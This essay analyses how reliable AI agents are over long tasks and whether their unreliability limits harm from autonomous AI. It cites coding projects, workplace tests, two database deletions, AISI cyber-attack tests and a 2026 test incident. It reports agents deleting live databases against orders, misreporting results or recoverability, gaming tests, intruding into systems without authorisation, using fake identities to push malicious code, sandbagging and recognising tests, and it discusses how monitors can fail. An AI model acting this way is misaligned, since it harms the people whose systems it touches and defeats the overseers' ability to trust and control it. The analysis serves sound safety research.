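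Human approval has since become less common by design. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that on most of its subscription plans, a classifier now screens each tool call, so the user is not asked to approve it. The classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The programmer Simon Willison notes that auto mode would have failed to stop the action in 11% of cases. He still prefers it to constant prompts, because people who have to click OK every few steps stop paying attention. If the classifier does stop 89% of destructive mistakes, they become about nine times rarer per step, but a user who then lets the agent run nine times as long faces about the original risk per run.

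### A compiler and a web browser

A few public projects have run far longer than 45 minutes. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

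Each session began in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier ones. Notes and progress files carried information between sessions. The agent claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work, merged its code with the other agents' and released the task. A new session then started. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents would work toward whatever passed them.

The hardest target was compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This is close to an exact procedure, since one badly translated file can stop the kernel from working. At first every agent found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that randomly chose most of the files to compile with GCC, an established compiler, and compiled the rest with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler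 had handled, and further trials narrowed it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But it couldn't build every project, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The code it generated for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit was 32, so it called GCC for that stage.

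Carlini found and published these faults himself, which is some reassurance in a company's report on its own product. Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, read the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*.

The agents wrote the code without a person directing them, but Carlini changed their working conditions when they ran into problems. He added the GCC test for this reason, and near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks on each change. He still couldn't fix several of the remaining faults, because new features and repairs frequently broke something else. The project is good evidence that agents can keep a very long job on track when strong tests expose their errors and somebody improves the tests along the way, but much weaker evidence about jobs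 without such tests.

The check on the web browser was less strict. In January 2026, the coding company Cursor had agents build it from scratch. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that they ran for a week without human intervention, and that the company's chief executive said the result "kind of works". Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how Cursor organised its long projects. Planning agents created tasks, worker agents did them, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether the project was complete. Hundreds of agents worked at once and wrote over a million lines of code.

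Willison tried the browser and saw a garbled tab name, wrongly styled buttons on Google's homepage and a huge plus icon floating beside one of them, according to his notes, reposted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). He had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and thought existing test suites for web standards would make the task much easier. Unlike a misplaced icon, a mistake in how the browser handles a security certificate could go unnoticed for a long time.

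Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, takes a much harsher view in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*. He argues that long runs seem to succeed because agents fail silently and carry on, which spreads their errors into later tasks. He writes that neither the compiler nor the browser worked, but this goes too far for the compiler, which built a working Linux kernel. His worry about tests is better founded, because agents sometimes delete failing tests or write the expected answers into the code to make the tests pass. Mutation testing can expose this by deliberately inserting faults to see whether the tests catch them. Gorman says it usually shows a high chance of unnoticed broken code, but he gives no figures.

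The MirrorCode benchmark, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, offers a more controlled comparison because neither the tasks nor the scores come from a company selling the agents. Agents work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, including programs tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

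### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most office work has no test suite, and a colleague or manager decides whether it is good enough. Epoch AI has tried to judge agents' work this way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch published the test on 17 November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*), and the six included the two models that then led its general index of AI capability.

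Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of this kind of test with slightly older models. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and the design of studies. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

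*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when Epoch scored their results against a list of what it would require of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that 65% doesn't mean two-thirds of the work is ready for automation, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. The remaining third may also be harder. Scores can rise a long way before many results become acceptable. If a task had 20 requirements, a model that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would meet all 20 only 36% of the time.

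Models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily. That failure does little harm, because an editor sees it immediately.

GPT-6 Astra made a more dangerous mistake while running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusions would have had no obvious reason to doubt them. Hong and colleagues caught the error because they were checking the work closely, which takes much of the time that delegation was meant to save.

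The averages are rough because they come from 11 tasks with one attempt at each, and Epoch's standards may not match another employer's. The collection also gets harder as models improve. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. The results are therefore better evidence about how agents fail than about the share of office work they can do.

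### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and hosting software. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his account, the agent ran a database command anyway after a query returned nothing. The command wiped the app's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

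When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had broken the freeze and that it had panicked. A language model would produce such an explanation whether or not it was accurate, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also wrote that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, but if he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. He also promised to make it easier to restore data from backups and to add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

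The accident that Alexey Grigorev described in early 2026 involved no broken order. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineers, and was using Claude Code to set up another website. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what exists in a state file. The accident developed in four steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates.
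2. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates.
3. He then supplied the old state file, which also listed the school's live systems, and the agent put it into use.
4. The agent proposed having Terraform destroy everything on the list, as a cleaner method than deleting items one by one, and ran the command.

Terraform followed the command exactly and deleted the school's live database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic backups. The agent had stated its plan openly, and the plan would have been reasonable if the state file had listed only the duplicates. Grigorev couldn't undo the deletion himself, but Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, set up separate backups and began reviewing Terraform's plans himself before anything ran.

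In both cases, the remedies mostly limited what an agent could destroy and made recovery easier, but did little to make its individual steps more accurate. That is sensible, since a separate backup helps with recovery from a mistake regardless of its cause.

Neither accident shows how often agents destroy data. People publish dramatic failures, especially when they already have an audience, but not the thousands of sessions in which the database survives. Companies also have reasons to keep their customers' accidents quiet. Even a very low rate could produce a steady supply of stories. If agents ran a million sessions a day and one in a million wiped a live database, there would be about one such accident every day. The two cases do show that these accidents happen, and that an agent can cause serious damage through steps that each look reasonable on their own to a person reading them.

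### Runs that stop and runs that carry on

Both deletions were noticed quickly because the data was obviously missing. An agent that stops altogether is even easier to deal with. During the compiler project, one agent accidentally ran a command that ended every copy of the program running its own loop. This shut the agent down and presumably caused some idle time.

In the shop's migration, an agent that stops at record 18,207 leaves a clear position to resume from, but if it skips the address and continues, it will report that it has finished, and the shop may discover the error only when parcels go astray. By then, some customers will have corrected their own entries and others will have placed new orders, so restoring the old database would erase good data along with the bad. Somebody has to work out when the error began, which records it affected and what other people did based on those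 records.

Regular checks limit this damage. A mistake that shifts every later record, and can occur anywhere in the list, spoils 20,000 records on average if nobody checks until the end. Comparing one record in every 500 with the original would cut that to about 250. But spot checks work only for errors that persist. Checking 1% of the records would almost certainly reveal the shifted addresses but would have only a 1% chance of finding a single swapped date of birth.

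Carlini's tests used a similar shortcut. To save time, an agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample stayed the same for each agent but differed between agents, so each could tell whether it had broken anything in its own sample, and together they still covered all the tests. This works when many agents share one project and a test can detect a wrong result. No such test existed for a report such as GPT-6 Astra's, so a person had to notice that the missing answers came from the setup.

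Claude Code often stops to ask which of several approaches the user prefers or to request missing information, but an agent can ask for help with a problem only if it has detected one. GPT-6 Astra misread the evidence of its mistake in its results.

Public records probably understate such errors, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed. Pakhomov and colleagues could count the wrong values left in supposedly finished plans only because they knew the right ones. Outside an experiment, someone would have had to check the plans to find these errors.

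## Risk assessments: whether unreliability holds back harm by autonomous AI

### The inability argument

An error that nobody notices can ruin a harmful plan as easily as a useful one. Suppose an agent set out to keep copies of itself running on computers its developer doesn't control. It would have to find the computers, move a very large file to each, start the copies, pay for them and keep all of this hidden for months. Each stage depends on the ones before, as in the shop's migration, and the agent would still have its usual faults. According to the inability argument, people are safe from such a plan because the agent isn't capable of completing it.

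A harmful plan may be harder to complete than useful work of the same length. Tests exposed many of the mistakes made by the agents that wrote the C compiler, and Carlini stepped in when they got stuck. An agent that acts against people's wishes can't ask them for help, and a mistake that would delay an ordinary agent by a few minutes may alert someone who stops it. With 99% accuracy per step and a separate 1% chance of being detected at each step, an agent would finish a 100-step plan 13% of the time, compared with 37% if nobody could detect it.

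Assessors can use this argument without knowing a model's goals, because a model that can't carry out a plan won't do so whatever its goals are. This is useful because tests of a model's goals can mislead if the model recognises them as tests and behaves well for that reason. But inability is also hard to establish. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools, or it may fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

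### Assessments that rely on limited capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used this argument to support its view that agents were not yet capable of causing a loss of control, and METR has relied on it several times since. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated R&D (AI systems taking over research and development). Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

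METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any key field. That evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model doing so. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but some of it existed only because the model had already been in use for months, so that part couldn't have informed the decision to release it.

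Anthropic published its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The part on misalignment covers the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic first claims there that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious damage unnoticed. Later claims concern the models' goals and the safeguards around them. Anthropic also says the first claim could fail because the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or because capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

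In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

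The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. They also used "capability" broadly, so a model may fail at a harmful plan because it lacks a skill or plans badly, as well as because it makes a mistake somewhere in a long sequence. The review therefore supports the general inability argument better than the narrower idea that mistakes in execution are what keeps people safe.

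If a risk assessment relies mainly on models' limited capability, it holds only as long as those limits do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, Anthropic raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated R&D at "low" but with less confidence, because models scored too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests for the results to reveal much. METR had far more access to Anthropic's private data for its November review than for the October one. In the November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

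Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, and notes that there are no settled methods for measuring it. METR's judgment about the July models may still be right, but for this reason we can infer little from it about models that a company will have finished by the following spring.

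Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, examined rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary of the assessment, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR found it plausible that agents could start a small rogue deployment but not that they could make it very robust. That fits the inability argument well, since starting a deployment takes far fewer correct steps than keeping it going while people try to stop it. But the assessment left out indirect ways in which AI could undermine human control, and some of those might not need a long plan.

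### Simulated attacks and self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures some of the relevant abilities directly. In its tests, an agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system.

With the same token limit, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best run by any model up to then reached step 22. A few months later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. The model had also finished the industrial scenario, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 3 of 10.

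If a single uncorrected error ended each run, six completions in ten attempts at the 32-step scenario would imply an accuracy of 98.4% per step. Agents can retry many failed steps, so their accuracy per step was probably lower. With only ten attempts, the plausible range for the true success rate is about 26% to 88%. The 7-step scenario was harder for Mythos Preview than the 32-step one, so an assessor can't judge how safe a target is by counting the steps needed to attack it.

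These networks were small and undefended, and the agent began with access to them. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and close off the route, so the completions don't show that the models could do the same to a well-defended target. But the tests also understate what the models can do. AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million increased progress by up to 59%, without requiring special skill from the operator, and it expects a further increase to help. The new version of Mythos Preview also did better than an earlier one. If a model fails a test, that result therefore applies only to the version and token budget tested.

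AISI also estimates time horizons for shorter security tasks, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, even though AISI had capped its tokens to keep the tests from becoming too easy. AISI says its tasks are not long enough to show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones. A test that a model passes every time can't support the inability argument, because it includes nothing the model is unable to do.

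Self-replication is closer to the loss-of-control scenario that worries people. In tests that AISI reported in 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time on tasks that make up parts of the process. AISI still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Both findings can be true because an agent has to complete every part. If replication required four such parts in a row, and an agent managed each 60% of the time, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. But models have improved a great deal since 2025, and an agent that managed each part 90% of the time would complete all four in 66% of attempts.

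### An espionage campaign with people in the loop

The best-documented case of unreliability hindering an attacker comes from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers got into a small number of their targets.

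Claude often made things up. According to TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025), it claimed to have obtained login details, but they didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check its findings themselves, and Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

The qualifier "fully autonomous" matters here. Made-up results slowed the attackers and probably made them miss some opportunities, but people checked the output, discarded what was false and carried on. Errors in an exact procedure can be repaired, and the harm to the victim is the same whether the agent or a person repairs them. So the campaign is evidence for the inability claim when agents act alone, but against it when they work with people. This evidence is limited to models from 2025 and to a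 campaign that Anthropic caught.

### When failed attempts can be repeated

Whether an attacker can try again depends on what happens after a failure. A simple illustration, with made-up numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, there is a probability d that somebody catches the failure and puts an end to the whole effort. Otherwise the agent tries again. The chance S that it eventually succeeds then satisfies

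S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

because the agent either succeeds at once or fails, escapes and is back where it started. Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success per attempt (p) | No failures caught | 10% caught | 50% caught | All caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 60% | 100% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

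When an agent can keep retrying, its unreliability protects people only if someone is watching for failures. An agent that fails 99% of the time is certain to succeed eventually if nobody catches it, after 100 attempts on average. If people catch 10% of its failures and stop it the first time they catch one, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. If they catch half, it falls to about 2%. When the chance of success per attempt (p) is much smaller than the share of failures caught (d), the overall chance of success is close to p/d, so catching twice as many failures roughly halves the risk.

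In the bottom row, catching failures hardly helps, because the agent usually succeeds without failing first. The inability argument no longer applies to an agent that is as good at a harmful plan as Mythos Preview was on the undefended company network, and such an agent has to be stopped before it succeeds.

The illustration assumes that attempts are independent and that p and d stay the same. METR's results suggest otherwise for repeats of a single task, but an agent can avoid this problem by trying different targets. An agent with a 1% chance against each of 30 independent targets has a 26% chance of getting into at least one. With a 10% chance against each, that rises to 96%. However, a failed attempt may alert defenders and raise d for the next one.

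Longer time horizons raise p, and how fast depends on the curve that relates success to task length. At the recent pace, an agent's horizon would double twice in about seven months. For a plan that starts with a 1% chance of success, those two doublings would raise the chance to 32% with a constant hazard, 13% with the Weibull curve (k = 0.6), and 4% with the log-logistic curve (b = 1). An assessor who had measured p perfectly would therefore still not know how long the margin would last without knowing which curve applies.

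Some harms need neither a long chain of steps nor many attempts. The agents that deleted Lemkin's and Grigorev's databases each did most of the damage with one command, without ill intent. Other harms can occur even when most attempts fail. A fraudster who messages a million people can succeed even if nearly all the messages fail. Agents have also broken into real systems by themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent under testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later slowed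 its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

None of these was a catastrophe, and METR's judgment was about catastrophes. The inability claim is still credible for plans that require months of hidden, coordinated work against people who respond. The claim has already been proved wrong for single intrusions and for attacks in which people correct the agent's mistakes.

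### The July 2026 test incident

One of AISI's own security tests shows the difference between catching a failure and ending the effort. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated security challenges. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer.

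The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but the refusal didn't stop the agent. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when an outside developer publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent replied with reassurances, pretended to have fixed the problem and tried again. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens. In terms of the illustration, d was close to zero even though people caught the failure several times, because none of them could switch the agent off.

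AISI could, and did so within about an hour of noticing, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Its general security monitoring detected the behaviour, because nobody had set up live monitoring for these tests. The attempts also weren't independent. One agent left messages, accounts and other material online that later agents working on the same challenge found and used, so a failed attempt can make the next one easier.

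AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful. The agent kept going through setbacks for a long time, as developers want an agent doing useful work to do, and did not lose its way in a long procedure. So the incident gives little support to the idea that unreliability prevented harm, and more support to ordinary precautions such as having a person review code from strangers.

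### Failures that are hard to foresee

An agent that fails at a harmful plan may still do harm while attempting it. The July agents achieved none of their most serious aims, but they deceived real people and left behind material that AISI and the software platform GitHub had to remove. In longer plans, an agent may stop after taking something down but before replacing it. Hägele and colleagues' comparison with industrial accidents fits these cases, although the agent in July pursued its aim somewhat consistently once it had started.

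It was much harder to predict whether the model would start taking unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. If the risk had been the same in every run, someone who tried the model three times would have had a 49% chance of seeing none. The risk probably varied, because faulty instructions in some runs made it look as if there were no permitted solution. Someone could have foreseen that part of the risk by checking the instructions, but AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the instructions were correct.

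Tests can easily miss rarer behaviour, and finding it afterwards can take a lot of work, as Anthropic's search for earlier incidents shows. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR, and they included a fourth incident from January.

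It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again, but no others that were as serious. This suggests such incidents were rare, but four in 481 million isn't a meaningful rate, because in many of the runs the model had no way to reach the internet. The review also depended on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude.

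Tests have a further problem if models behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. When AISI and Anthropic tested newer models in similar situations, the models did much less of what Mythos 5 had done in July. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic partly attributed the change to better training, while AISI couldn't rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised the test. Both explanations fit the test results, but they imply very different behaviour in use.

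This also affects the inability argument, because an assessor who can't trust tests of a model's goals will rely more on tests of its capabilities, and those tests are saturating. Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of their update for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

Safeguards can also fail for the same reasons as the agents they guard against. AISI says that one leading model typically monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning, and warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. According to URIBurner, monitors in METR's assessment of the four companies caught more than 80% of the misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, but real misbehaviour may look different from what the testers invented.

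A longer harmful plan can give a monitor more chances to catch it. If a monitor recognised each suspicious action only 5% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would miss all of 100 such actions in just 0.6% of cases. In the inability argument, the same arithmetic makes an agent likely to fail over a long procedure. But a monitor's misses may be no more independent than voters' errors are. A monitor that doesn't recognise one kind of action as harmful will probably pass every repetition of it, and a monitor built on the same model as the agent may accept the same bad justifications for harmful actions.

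A safeguard can also be missing for a long time without anyone noticing. According to the security blog's account of Anthropic's August report, the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology had an eleven-month gap. Anthropic discovered it only afterwards and revised its earlier assessment of that risk. During such a gap, the classifier is no more likely to catch a long plan than a short one.
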